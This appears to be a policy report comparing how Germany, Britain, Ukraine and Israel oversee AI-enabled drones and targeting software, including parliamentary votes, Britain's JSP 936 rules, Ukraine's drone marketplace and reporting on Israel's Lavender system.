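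The same committee had treated an earlier drone differently. In December 2020 the Social Democrats refused to support arming the Bundeswehr's leased Heron TP drones and called for a wider debate on the ethics. The committee approved the weapons only in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Members can therefore use a contract vote to hold up a weapon over how soldiers will use it, though by 2026 most of them no longer wanted to.

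The qualification condition is the closest the committee came to a rule on reliability. The Virtus passed tests with live warheads in August, and the HX-2 passed in November at the Bundeswehr's range in Meppen. According to *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), a Bundeswehr press text reprinted by CPM Defence Network, the drones had to hit assigned targets reliably and the warheads had to work. Those tests don't establish whether the software would propose a farm truck as a target. Other parts of qualification may cover that, but the Bundeswehr has not published the criteria. As of 19 November, qualification was still under way, and the firm orders covered only the munitions needed for it.

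### German policy on autonomous weapons

Members may have thought that existing policy had settled the question. The coalition agreements of 2018 and 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons beyond human control, and German diplomats have argued for an international ban on them. At the United Nations talks in Geneva in 2022, Germany and several other European countries proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and limiting other autonomous weapons.

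In line with this policy, the Bundeswehr writes in its press text that its new drones attack "after a decision by the operator". Particle.news' *Germany Sets 2026 Contracts for Loitering Munitions After Successful Tests* reports that, after a December 2025 trial that linked reconnaissance drones with loitering munitions, officials also stressed human decisions.

But a ban on weapons "completely" outside human control would forbid very little, because a lawyer could argue that a human was still in control even if a commander set only the area, the time and the type of target. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must approve such a weapon, and Germany is not known to have published an equivalent.

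The contracts make this gap more important. According to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026), they contain an innovation clause meant to keep the drones' technology current for years. Jamming reportedly cut the link between operators and HX-2 drones in Ukraine, so the army will have good reason to want software that can finish an attack alone. If Helsing or Stark supplied an update that let the drone choose another target after losing its link, the ministry might be able to accept it under the existing contract. The committee's threshold for review is a sum of money, so an update could change who selects the target without costing enough to require a new vote.

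### Who else decides

The ministry sets the requirement, arranges the Article 36 legal review and decides which contracts to propose. Its procurement office in Koblenz (BAAINBw) manages the contracts and the qualification tests. The office has the technical staff that the committee lacks, and its engineers could refuse to pass a drone. But they work for the ministry that wants it, and Pistorius could press them to hurry. Development, testing and preparation for service partly overlap in these contracts to save time, which makes a late failure more awkward.

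The army decides how to organise and train the drone units. Its chief, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, plans six, with the first ready in 2027 and the others by 2029. The Bundeswehr intends to begin training with the new drones before the end of 2026.

The full Bundestag has a separate power over the drones' use. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs parliament's consent to send armed forces into operations abroad, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission, area, duration, cost, maximum number of troops and their capabilities. Members can approve or reject the request but not amend it, and they can later withdraw their consent. In an emergency, the government may act first and seek consent afterwards.

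This vote will probably come too late to set rules for the drones in Lithuania. The government treats the brigade as a peacetime presence in an allied country, which needs a mandate only if the troops are likely to be drawn into fighting. If Russia attacked, members of parliament would be deciding whether to defend Lithuania, and few would vote against that because of a drone's error rate. The vote is more useful for a distant mission that the government plans months ahead. Before the request for a mandate reached parliament, parties in the governing coalition could insist that it exclude strike drones or limit where troops may use them.

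### Is contract approval strong leverage?

The committee can refuse a named product before the ministry commits any money to it, and the ministry cannot grant itself a waiver. The press usually reports the committee's decision within hours. Because the committee approved only part of the money, its members will have another chance to refuse when they know more. In the Pentagon, a similar refusal would have to come from officials whom the deputy secretary can overrule.

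The usual reply is that members have too little time and no engineers of their own. According to Chomsky's *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects*, the committee approved 30 military projects worth €50 billion on 17 December 2025, and 103 during that year. Even a ten-hour meeting that day would have allowed only 20 minutes per project. Members can notice that a price has doubled by comparing two numbers, but to find out whether a recognition model mistakes tractors for tanks, they would need test data and someone who could explain it. Members of the governing parties also rarely want to defeat their own minister.

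The shortage of expertise is a weaker excuse for leaving out human control, because members did not need to understand the software to set a rule about human control. They could have required the ministry to return to the committee before accepting any update that lets a drone attack a target no operator has selected. They wrote a similar rule about money, and the ministry accepted it. They could also have asked for the rate of false targets alongside the hit rate.

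Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the defence committee, wants to abolish the contract proposals and involve parliament earlier in procurement, according to *Röwekamp will Beschaffungsvorlagen abschaffen* (2026). Earlier involvement could improve safety, since a requirement for human control is easiest to add before a company has designed the drone. But if members gave up the later vote in exchange, they could not stop a contract that ignored their requests.

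## Britain's JSP 936: AI safety rules set inside the defence ministry

Britain has no parliamentary vote like the one in Berlin. Its main safety rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), a directive the Ministry of Defence wrote for its own staff. The current text is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers both target-finding software and chatbots for personnel work, so it would clearly apply to a British version of Maven. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover Maven.

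Everyone who works for the ministry must follow JSP 936, from the first research on a system until its disposal. JSP 936 places no direct duties on suppliers, but staff who hire a company must make the company show that it can deliver AI reliable enough for the intended use. AI that was already in service must comply only as far as possible. Search engines and low-risk office tools are exempt.

JSP 936 does not ban any type of system. The ministry argues that what matters is how a system works, not what it does, and thinks almost any concept could be delivered responsibly. The directive's central requirement is "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Each project team decides what is appropriate and must write down where people are involved and who is accountable.

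Each large part of the ministry, such as the Army or the equipment agency, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). These officers make sure their organisation has procedures for managing AI risks, but they do not test or certify systems. Once a year, each organisation's board sends a statement of compliance to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants.

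### The five risk ratings

Every use of AI gets one of five ethical risk ratings, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second permanent under secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
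| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

Suppose the British Army wants software that scans drone video and ranks vehicles for its artillery to hit. The project team must assess the ethical risks at the outset, including the risks to civilians near the targets. If the software misidentified an ambulance as a missile launcher, people could die, so the team initially rates the risk as severe. As a safeguard, it then requires an analyst to check each suggestion against a second source before anyone fires.

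The final rating depends on the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. The team that wants the software makes an assumption about how reliable the analyst will be, and that assumption determines who can refuse the software. If the team assumes that the analyst will catch nearly every mistake, the rating might fall to moderate, and the Army could approve its own software. If the team expects a tired analyst to accept most of 200 suggestions a night without properly checking them, the rating stays at severe and the decision goes to the second permanent under secretary.

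Projects that use AI to apply force get "special attention", but a minister won't necessarily see them. Staff must refer them to the ministry's AI policy unit if their risk rating is high enough to require top-level approval. The detailed method for assessing ethical risk is in Part 2 of the directive, which is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's research laboratory.

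### What the project must keep

The evidence requirements are more demanding. For the artillery software, the team would need:

- an analysis of the hazards that the AI introduces;
- written limits on use, such as open country in daylight;
- performance targets, with tests inside those limits and at their edges, and proof that the software behaves safely beyond them;
- separate data for training, testing and independent verification, with a record of where the data came from.

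When the Army takes over the software from its developers, its own RAISO must understand and accept the risk. If the supplier retrains the model, testers must check that it does both its old and new tasks properly. A change in how troops use it requires reassessing human control. These rules would cover the update that let the hypothetical drone choose its own target, if somebody recognised the update as a material change.

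Staff must halt a project that is causing severe harm or presents a catastrophic risk, and must withdraw a fielded system that behaves outside acceptable bounds. The rule is strong as written, but it works only if the ministry learns of the harm. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026), who writes for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

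The directive also permits "tailoring". If a project cannot meet a requirement, its staff must assess and manage the extra risk, but the directive does not require anyone outside the project's own chain of approval to agree. In a cover note, the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells staff who fall short to plan a route to compliance. That was realistic in 2024, when many of the supporting tools did not exist, but the ministry set no end date for the transition.

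### Revision and compliance

The directive calls for a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. The ministry does not appear to have published a new version. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, written after the government released its Defence Investment Plan in summer 2026, still quotes the 2024 wording.

Officials were already considering changes in late 2025, and a revised directive could be stricter or looser. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that officials told the panel, a group of outside experts, that they wanted to refresh the policy and look for ways to strengthen it. The panel suggested covering AI agents and giving people better ways to disagree with a machine, but also paying more attention to "the ethical risks of not using AI". The panel had last met ten months earlier, and members asked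 to meet more often. In June 2026 the defence secretary and senior leaders wrote to staff, in the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), about the importance of adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries.

The best public evidence on compliance is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of the first annual statements. Seventeen organisations had appointed a RAISO, including the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, which the ministry owns. The ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage". Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The most significant problem across all the statements was a shortage of qualified people.

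The ministry concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity, but readers cannot check this because the summary does not state how many AI systems the organisations run, how many received each rating, or whether anyone refused or halted a project. It ends with a promise to carry out the report's recommendations, which the published version does not list.

Outside specialists also see a gap between policy and practice. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) describes the directive as a foundation that still needs methods, guidance and skilled staff. CSIS found that the directive's duties to monitor AI and recheck modified models had not yet become concrete contract terms. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook that the law firm Burges Salmon regards as an important guide to the evidence the ministry expects.

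Faster buying will make the shortage of staff more serious. CSIS reports that the ministry opened a three-month route for buying software and AI in April 2026, and that contracts above £20 million had previously taken six and a half years on average. Three months may be enough to compare prices and run a demonstration, but it is a short time to collect independent data, test the artillery software in bad weather and find somebody qualified to judge the results.

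### The Digital Targeting Web

JSP 936 will be hardest to apply to programs made of many connected parts. The Digital Targeting Web, for example, is meant to link sensors, the people who decide on attacks, and weapons across all the armed forces. The government announced it in May 2025, and the Strategic Defence Review promised more than £1 billion for it the following month. A basic version was due in 2026. The review recommended delivering the web itself in 2027, and the government accepted that date without a separate vote in Parliament.

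*The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, found in November 2026 that the initiative had made significant progress. It recommended giving the web's leaders more authority and money, because they have to coordinate organisations that have their own budgets. RUSI also points out that the web was never supposed to be a single product. Separate contracts can supply its parts, and the Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* sets industry six challenges, including helping commanders make decisions faster.

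This structure makes the risk ratings less reliable. One model might detect vehicles, a second combine the sightings, a third rank them and a fourth propose which gun should fire. Each might reasonably be rated moderate because it only passes information on, but together they could steer an officer towards a strike that nobody has checked from start to finish. The directive requires staff to consider failures that spread between systems, but has them rate each use of AI separately. Rating the whole chain would solve this if one official had the authority to assess and refuse it.

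The ministry held a competition for some of the Army's targeting software. It delivers ASGARD, the Army's targeting program, mainly through an "open framework", a list of approved suppliers that it reopens periodically. According to a Ministry of Defence notice (2026), the framework followed a competitive dialogue, in which the ministry discussed possible solutions with bidders, and is worth £180 million over three years from 26 January 2026. CSIS puts its value at £900 million, perhaps because it includes later rounds, and counts 26 suppliers.

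### Palantir's contracts

The ministry has bought from Palantir very differently. In September 2025 the government announced a partnership with Palantir that could lead to defence work worth up to £750 million over five years. That December the ministry awarded the company a £240 million contract without competition. Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, does not report which official or minister approved it.

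Under the Procurement Act 2023, the ministry had 90 days to publish the contract or state that it was withholding the text for security or commercial reasons. It did neither. It first offered a redacted copy on request, an option Amin says is not in the act, and later blamed an "admin error". The contract was still unpublished on 12 November 2026, more than six months after the deadline.

Until the ministry publishes the contract, outsiders can't tell whether Palantir must give testers access, report faults or help with the evidence that JSP 936 requires. For foreign AI, the directive requires the RAISO to be satisfied that the product meets British policy and to obtain a statement of ethical assurance. The 2025 compliance summary contains no such statement for any named product.

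Palantir also helped to shape the rules for buying software. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, report that the company led a private review for the ministry at about the time it won the contract. Its British head, Louis Mosley, presented the results to the defence minister Luke Pollard in February 2026. The review recommended less paperwork, lighter scrutiny of new deals and the expansion of existing contracts without fresh competition. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright. A big supplier knows where the process wastes time, but Palantir stood to gain from expanding existing contracts. Lighter scrutiny of new deals would also give the ministry less opportunity to ask for test results.

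The total spent with Palantir is uncertain. *Revealed* (Colbert, 2026) found that the government as a whole had spent or agreed to spend at least £992 million with the company. According to Amin, the Financial Times reported that the defence ministry had spent £186 million on Palantir over a decade, and that this spending did not appear in the ministry's published contracts.

### What Parliament can do

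Members of Parliament learned of the £240 million award after the ministry had made it. When they demanded an explanation in the Commons on 10 February 2026, a minister had to defend the decision, but the ministry did not reopen it.

MPs could not have stopped the Palantir contract through the budget either. The Commons votes on the defence estimates, which request money in a few large totals, such as day-to-day and capital spending. MPs can vote to reduce a total, but they cannot move money between projects or attach a condition to one system. An MP who objected to the contract would have to vote against money that also pays for submarines and barracks. The contract is worth less than 0.1% of the £298 billion in the Defence Investment Plan. Governments also treat the estimates as a test of confidence, so their own MPs almost never vote against them. The usual example of a defeat is from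 1919, over funding for a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor.

Select committees have more time and can call expert witnesses. The House of Lords set up a special committee on AI in weapon systems, which reported in December 2023. One of its recommendations was that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* praised the committee's "thorough and thought-provoking analysis", but the government declined to adopt the definition. JSP 936 later described autonomous systems in general, though staff do not use that description to decide which weapons need senior approval.

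It is hard to trace any rule in JSP 936 to the Lords. The directive's reference list includes the ministry's own strategies and technical standards, but not the committee's report. By May 2024 officials were asking the ethics panel for advice on how to carry out the directive rather than on its text, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

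The House of Commons Defence Committee examined the ministry's AI skills in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*. According to CSIS, the committee found a shortage of AI specialists and thought their expertise had little influence on buying decisions. The ministry has since developed a course called "How to buy AI" and plans to appoint a head of the AI profession. These changes address the committee's criticism, but the ministry had probably planned part of the work already, because the first recruits to a related training program arrived in March 2025, only weeks after the report.

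The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, can read contracts that are closed to the public. It examines whether a department got value for money, usually after the department has committed the money, and is not allowed to question the merits of a policy. Amin and Geoghegan report that Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption has asked the office to examine whether the ministry followed its conflict-of-interest rules. Such an audit could embarrass the ministry and lead to better rules, but it would not establish whether Palantir's software can recognise an ambulance.

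### Should the ministry write its own rules?

Internal rules have practical advantages over a vote in Parliament. Officials can see classified test data, and they join a project while its design is still cheap to change. Officials also provide continuity between ministers. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that Britain had three defence secretaries between the start of summer and September.

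Like the Pentagon under Directive 3000.09, the ministry judges its own projects. It chooses the rating, approves the result and can rewrite JSP 936. If a minister overruled a refusal by the second permanent under secretary, the public would probably never know. English courts can hold a department to its published policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it. But anyone who sued would first have to discover the breach, and the ministry could reply that JSP 936 allows tailoring.

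Secrecy about particular weapons is often justified, but it does not explain why the ministry publishes no totals. Without naming any system or project, it could report each year how many systems received each rating, how many approvals officials refused and how many projects they halted. If hundreds of systems were rated moderate and none severe, the Defence Committee would know to ask why.

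## Ukraine's drone marketplace: combat units that choose what to buy

A Ukrainian brigade picks the drone model it wants from an online catalogue, and the state pays. Drones in stock arrive eight days after the order on average. No parliamentary committee votes on the purchase, and the brigade does not need lengthy approval from above.

Two government bodies run the system. Brave1, which the government created in 2023 to support defence start-ups, publishes a catalogue called Brave1 Market. The Defence Procurement Agency, part of the defence ministry, runs DOT-Chain Defence, a website with its own catalogue. The agency also uses the site to handle contracts, delivery records and payment.

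DOT-Chain Defence opened in July 2025 to 12 brigades, which could choose among 138 models from 15 makers, according to Janes. h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the marketplace had delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items worth over 100 billion hryvnias (about $2.2 billion). That averages nearly 100,000 items a month, at about $1,500 each. More than 500 units now have access. But the agency bought only one in five of its drones through the marketplace, so officials in Kyiv still choose most of them.

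Units pay with a budget from the ministry, which each unit spends in DOT-Chain Defence, and with points, which they spend in Brave1 Market. They earn points for verified strikes, reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuations. In the first year of the current points scheme, which began in August 2025, units used points to order about 500,000 items worth $1 billion, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders*. Those orders also pass through DOT-Chain Defence, so the totals for the two systems probably overlap.

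### From a strike to a delivery

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence* describes how drone crews earn points for their units. A crew that destroys a Russian tank, for example, uploads video of the strike to Delta, the military's secure battlefield software. Officials check the video and credit the unit with points. *How DOT-Chain Defence is changing rules of game for Ukraine’s drone industry* lists 40 points for a tank and 6 for an infantryman, though the ministry may have changed these values since.

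An authorised member of the unit then chooses a drone in Brave1 Market and places the order, which moves to DOT-Chain Defence. The agency and the maker sign a supplementary agreement for the order there, and the delivery period starts. The maker arranges the handover directly with the unit. When the drones arrive, the unit signs a delivery note. The maker, the unit's commander and the agency sign an acceptance certificate, and the agency pays the maker.

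The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade was the first unit to receive drones this way, six days after ordering them, according to Digital State's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. Orders paid for from a unit's budget follow the same steps, except that they start in DOT-Chain Defence and don't require a strike.

The commander's signature confirms that the unit accepted the goods. It does not show that anyone has tested how well the software recognises targets.

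### How a drone gets into the catalogue

A maker needs a contract with the agency (Агенція оборонних закупівель) before units can order its drone. Most drones also need codification, the ministry's formal approval of a model for military use. *Як виробникам доєднатись до маркетплейсу зброї DOT-Chain Defence*, the agency's guide for makers, makes an exception for small FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Units can buy these with points before codification if the maker submits a certificate of conformity, a document admitting the drone to service or a positive report from joint tests.

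Much of the other paperwork concerns the company and the price. For example, an expert must value the drone, and the valuation expires after six months. Makers don't have to report how often the software picks out the wrong object, or whether it can choose a target by itself. The guide has no separate process for drones with AI guidance.

Checks on individual drones have become less independent. Military representatives used to inspect the products, but according to the guide, their role would end on 1 January 2026. Under the new system, the maker tests each drone and issues its own quality certificate. The guide also describes a planned state program to certify production. Such certification can show that a factory works consistently, but not that the drones' software can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

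On 25 November 2026 the cabinet simplified codification again. Укрінформ's *Кабмін спростив кодифікацію нових зразків дронів, РЕБ та вибухових речовин* quotes Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi as saying that drone makers no longer have to wait for officials to establish that the military needs their model. Dropping that step is reasonable, since units now show what they need by ordering it. For jamming equipment that has passed its tests, codification will take ten days, and the maker will be responsible for the accuracy of the data.

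The agency also signs contracts for new products that are still being codified, but it attaches a condition to the advance payment, according to РБК-Україна's *Тактичні ракети, літаки та 5 000 пікапів* (2026).

### Does AI guidance work?

In the most common form of AI guidance, the pilot marks a target and the software follows it after jamming cuts the radio link. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These broad estimates do not come from a controlled trial, and they do not measure how often a drone hit something the pilot had misidentified. The German HX-2 drone, which was supposed to have such software, reportedly did much worse in Ukraine, though its maker disputes this.

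Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, reported that Ukrainian units hit more than 151,200 targets in March 2026, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). If the figure is based on the videos in Delta, it is better evidence than most battlefield claims. But the ministry is reporting on a program it runs, and the total number of hits does not measure reliability without the number of launches. The published figures also do not separate drones with AI guidance from the rest.

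Combat units have detailed information about the drones they choose from. Since October 2025 they have been able to rate each drone from 1 to 5 and describe its strengths and weaknesses in combat, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The military can now submit ratings and feedback on drones* (2025). Many also deal directly with makers. In LB.ua's *Marketplace or tender?* (2026), Arsen Zhumadilov, then director of the procurement agency, said units prefer makers that will reconfigure a product when necessary.

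That is good service, but a reconfigured drone may not behave like the one that passed the tests. To sell an additional product, a maker must submit the full set of documents again, but the guide has no rule about new software for a product already on sale.

### What officials in Kyiv still decide

The ministry decides how much units can spend and which of them may use the marketplace. *70% of UAV procurement in 2026 to go through DOT-Chain Defence* reported that in late 2025 the ministry planned to put 70% of its 2026 drone purchases through the marketplace. By June 2026 a new team at the ministry had dropped that target. Zhumadilov said the marketplace would keep the funding allocated at the start of the year but get no more.

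The General Staff orders most of the other drones. Since March 2026 it has had to choose them from a ministry ranking that combines units' orders with combat results, so the units' choices also influence central purchases.

But the ministry is now moving purchases to tenders, which do not use the ranking. In June it opened its first competitive tender for medium-range strike drones, specifying the performance it wanted instead of naming products, according to Костенко's *Україна вперше запускає конкурентний тендер на рекордну закупівлю middle strike-дронів* (2026). LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026) notes that the main criterion is the lowest price. Zhumadilov expected tenders to save money and help small makers that had never received a central order. The drawback is that a drone that crews dislike could win on price. Officials could still use the specification to set a maximum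 rate of false targets for every bidder.

Officials also decide how many points each target is worth. In early December the ministry began awarding five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone as for an ordinary Shahed, according to Finance.ua's *Військові отримуватимуть єБали за знищення реактивних «шахедів»*. The ministry wanted units to make good use of fast interceptors and autonomous turrets.

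The government also licenses arms exports, though in June it had not decided whether the procurement agency would handle export contracts. The guide for makers does not mention any Ukrainian equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

The people in charge changed several times in 2026. On 15 July, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov, who had been defence minister for six months (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*). The dismissal followed a meeting with military leaders, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Fedorov Sacked As Zelenskyy Continue Cabinet Shuffle*. As he left, Fedorov argued that open tenders had saved $100 million and exposed corruption in the ministry (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Fedorov Says Defense Procurement Reform Saved $100M and Exposed Corruption*).

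On 19 August parliament appointed Yevhenii Khmara, a former acting head of the Security Service, by 312 votes, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine appoints new foreign, defense ministers* (2026). Artem Romaniukov became acting head of the procurement agency in September. The marketplace kept growing throughout, so it does not seem to depend on one minister, although the 70% target lasted only a few months.

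### A safety rule for software that changes every week

Suppose a drone maker sends out new guidance software every Friday, and one version lets the software choose a new target. Officials or donors could try to catch that change at four points.

| Decision point | Who could refuse | Would a rule there cover the update? |
|---|---|---|
| Codification | Defence ministry | Only if a change in what the software does requires new approval |
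| Listing and orders | Procurement agency | Yes, for new orders, if makers must declare changes |
| Access to combat data | Officials who control the data | Yes, for makers that need the data |
| Foreign funding | Donor governments | Probably not, unless the donor asks about software |

If the ministry repeated codification every week, most updates would stop. It could instead approve a drone for particular functions, such as following a target that a pilot has marked. The maker could then improve the tracking freely, but would need a new approval before the drone could select a target itself. The ministry would have to trust the maker to report such a change, or someone would have to compare the versions.

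The agency signs a supplementary agreement for each order, so it could check for software changes more often by requiring the maker to list every change since the previous order. A popular Ukrainian maker might sign several of these agreements in a month, while a Pentagon program manager may sign one production contract in several years. The requirement would also have to cover drones already in units' stores, since a maker can update those without a new order.

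The agency would have to be willing to enforce such a clause. As of June it often fined makers for late deliveries but had not disqualified any company for a breach. The few applicants it turned away were under sanctions, bankrupt or selling imports. When a unit complains about service, agency staff contact the maker informally. Zhumadilov was considering a contractual deadline for resolving complaints but was in no hurry, because "any regulation is, in a sense, a restriction".

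Officials could also use combat video as leverage over drone makers. Developers need recent footage to train software to recognise new vehicles and camouflage, and the military holds a large supply in its Delta system. Officials could share it only with makers that test each new software version on a fixed set of labelled images and report the errors. A computer can run the test in hours, so makers could still release weekly updates. The condition would have less effect on a maker that gets footage directly from combat units.

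Foreign donors have set strict conditions on the weapons they supply. The United States did not let Ukraine fire American ATACMS missiles deep into Russia until November 2024, and Ukraine had no other source of those missiles. Donors have less influence over drones that Ukraine designs and builds. Under the "Danish model", Denmark pays Ukrainian makers directly after checking that they can deliver. Denmark could also ask for tests of their guidance software, but if it refused to pay for a drone, Ukraine could buy it from its own budget and spend the Danish money on something else. Few allies would also want to delay weapons for a country under attack.

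Other governments may end up with the same gaps. NATO, France and the United States have announced similar platforms, according to InternetUA's *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів* (2026). РБК-Україна reports that Russia has a copy called Roi.Market, where sponsors can pay for orders.

### Do users catch faults fastest?

Crews probably find most faults sooner than any test office could. If an update makes a drone lose its target behind trees, a crew will know within a day, tell the maker and perhaps order another model. Units also have reason to avoid unreliable drones, because each failure wastes points or money. No test range could reproduce the jamming, weather and terrain that tens of thousands of drones encounter every month.

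However, the threat that units will buy elsewhere is weaker than it looks. Zhumadilov said that some units keep buying from the same large makers and are not inclined to reconsider, so makers compete on brand more than price.

Crews can also notice some faults more easily than others. They can tell that a drone has failed when it falls in a field, but one that follows the wrong truck may still explode as designed, destroying its camera. If the truck was behind Russian lines, nobody from the unit can go and check which truck it hit.

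The points scheme does little to correct this. A crew can earn points for destroying a truck but earns none for calling off the attack because the truck might belong to a farmer. The ministry's published descriptions mention no deduction for a mistaken strike. Points are surely a minor motive for soldiers defending their own country, and many of the civilians at risk are Ukrainians. But the ministry changes the point values to influence what units attack, so it evidently expects them to affect behaviour.

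Requiring video is a partial safeguard, because an official who sees a civilian car can refuse the points. It also gives Ukraine a large archive of strikes, and the US Senate's draft would require the Pentagon to build one too. The archive is probably incomplete, since crews have little reason to upload their mistakes. The ministry could award points for reporting a fault or a wrong target, along with the software version involved. Deducting points for mistakes would probably work less well, because crews would withhold those videos.

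## Israel's targeting software: tools built inside military intelligence

Israeli military intelligence wrote its own targeting software. Two of its tools became widely known during the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to bomb, and Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to be militants. Most details about them come from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The army has confirmed that it uses the Gospel but disputes most of what the officers said about Lavender.

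### Who built the tools

In 2019 the army set up a Targets Administrative Division of hundreds of officers and soldiers to produce targets with the help of AI, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the division's system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. One member of the division said that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated.

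+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) revealed the software of that name, drawing on accounts from six intelligence officers. They said a military data science team trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with similar characteristics, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Anyone above a cutoff became a potential target. A source who had worked with the team said the training data included information about civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to pick out other civilians.

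In a private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool similar to Lavender that ranked people by their likeness to known militants. The officer said that the army had first used it in May 2021 and that people made the final decisions. The sources said the army developed Lavender for the current war, so it may be a later version of that tool or a separate one.

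### What the army disputes

The army answered in a statement, which the Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

| Subject | +972 Magazine's sources | The army | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates people and marks targets | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence | The 2023 lecture described a rating machine |
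| Human check | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male | An analyst must independently verify each target | No public records |
| Civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Up to 15 or 20 in the first weeks | Officers assess each strike individually | The New York Times reported an order allowing up to 20 |
| Bombs | Unguided bombs for junior militants | A clear majority of all munitions were precision-guided | CNN reported a US estimate that about 45% of air-dropped munitions were unguided |

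The army also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture. A few days later, an army spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about suspected militants, according to UPI (2024).

Both accounts of the human check could be accurate, because the army described its directives and the sources described what officers did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems, though its analyst thinks the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the army's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

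The article's sources don't entirely agree. Some said the army gave blanket approval to act on Lavender's output about two weeks into the war. Another said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If both are right, the blanket approval covered fewer strikes than the article as a whole suggests.

### 90% accuracy and a 20-second check

According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff manually checked Lavender once before the blanket approval. They took a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After that, officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name.

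The sources said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake. A sample of 300 people leaves a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true number could plausibly be between 2,400 and 5,000. It is unknown how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

A senior officer, whom the article calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and listened for a male voice. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour per name. The check could catch a woman using a militant's phone, but not his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones passed to other men.

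The 90% figure also depended on where officers set the cutoff. B. said that they lowered it when they ran short of targets, and that Lavender then marked more police officers and civil defence staff. A sample taken at a higher cutoff would be little evidence of the longer list's accuracy. "Affiliated with Hamas" was also a loose standard, so a checker might have counted a police officer as a correct result.

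The army rejects the premise of this calculation because it denies that Lavender produced a list of people approved for attack. It did not give its own error rate or review time in its statement.

Even if the sources are right about the error rate, the number of civilian deaths allowed per strike probably mattered more. Suppose officers approve 100 strikes on homes and allow up to 15 civilian deaths in each. At 90% accuracy, ten strikes hit the home of a man who is not a militant, but the allowance permits up to 1,500 civilian deaths across all 100 strikes. Raising accuracy to 99% would spare nine of those ten homes, while cutting the allowance to five would lower the maximum by 1,000 deaths.

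### The orders after 7 October

Commanders set the limit on how many civilians a strike could endanger. In December 2024 The New York Times, citing military records and interviews, reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership had authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack, but said it had continued to obey the law.

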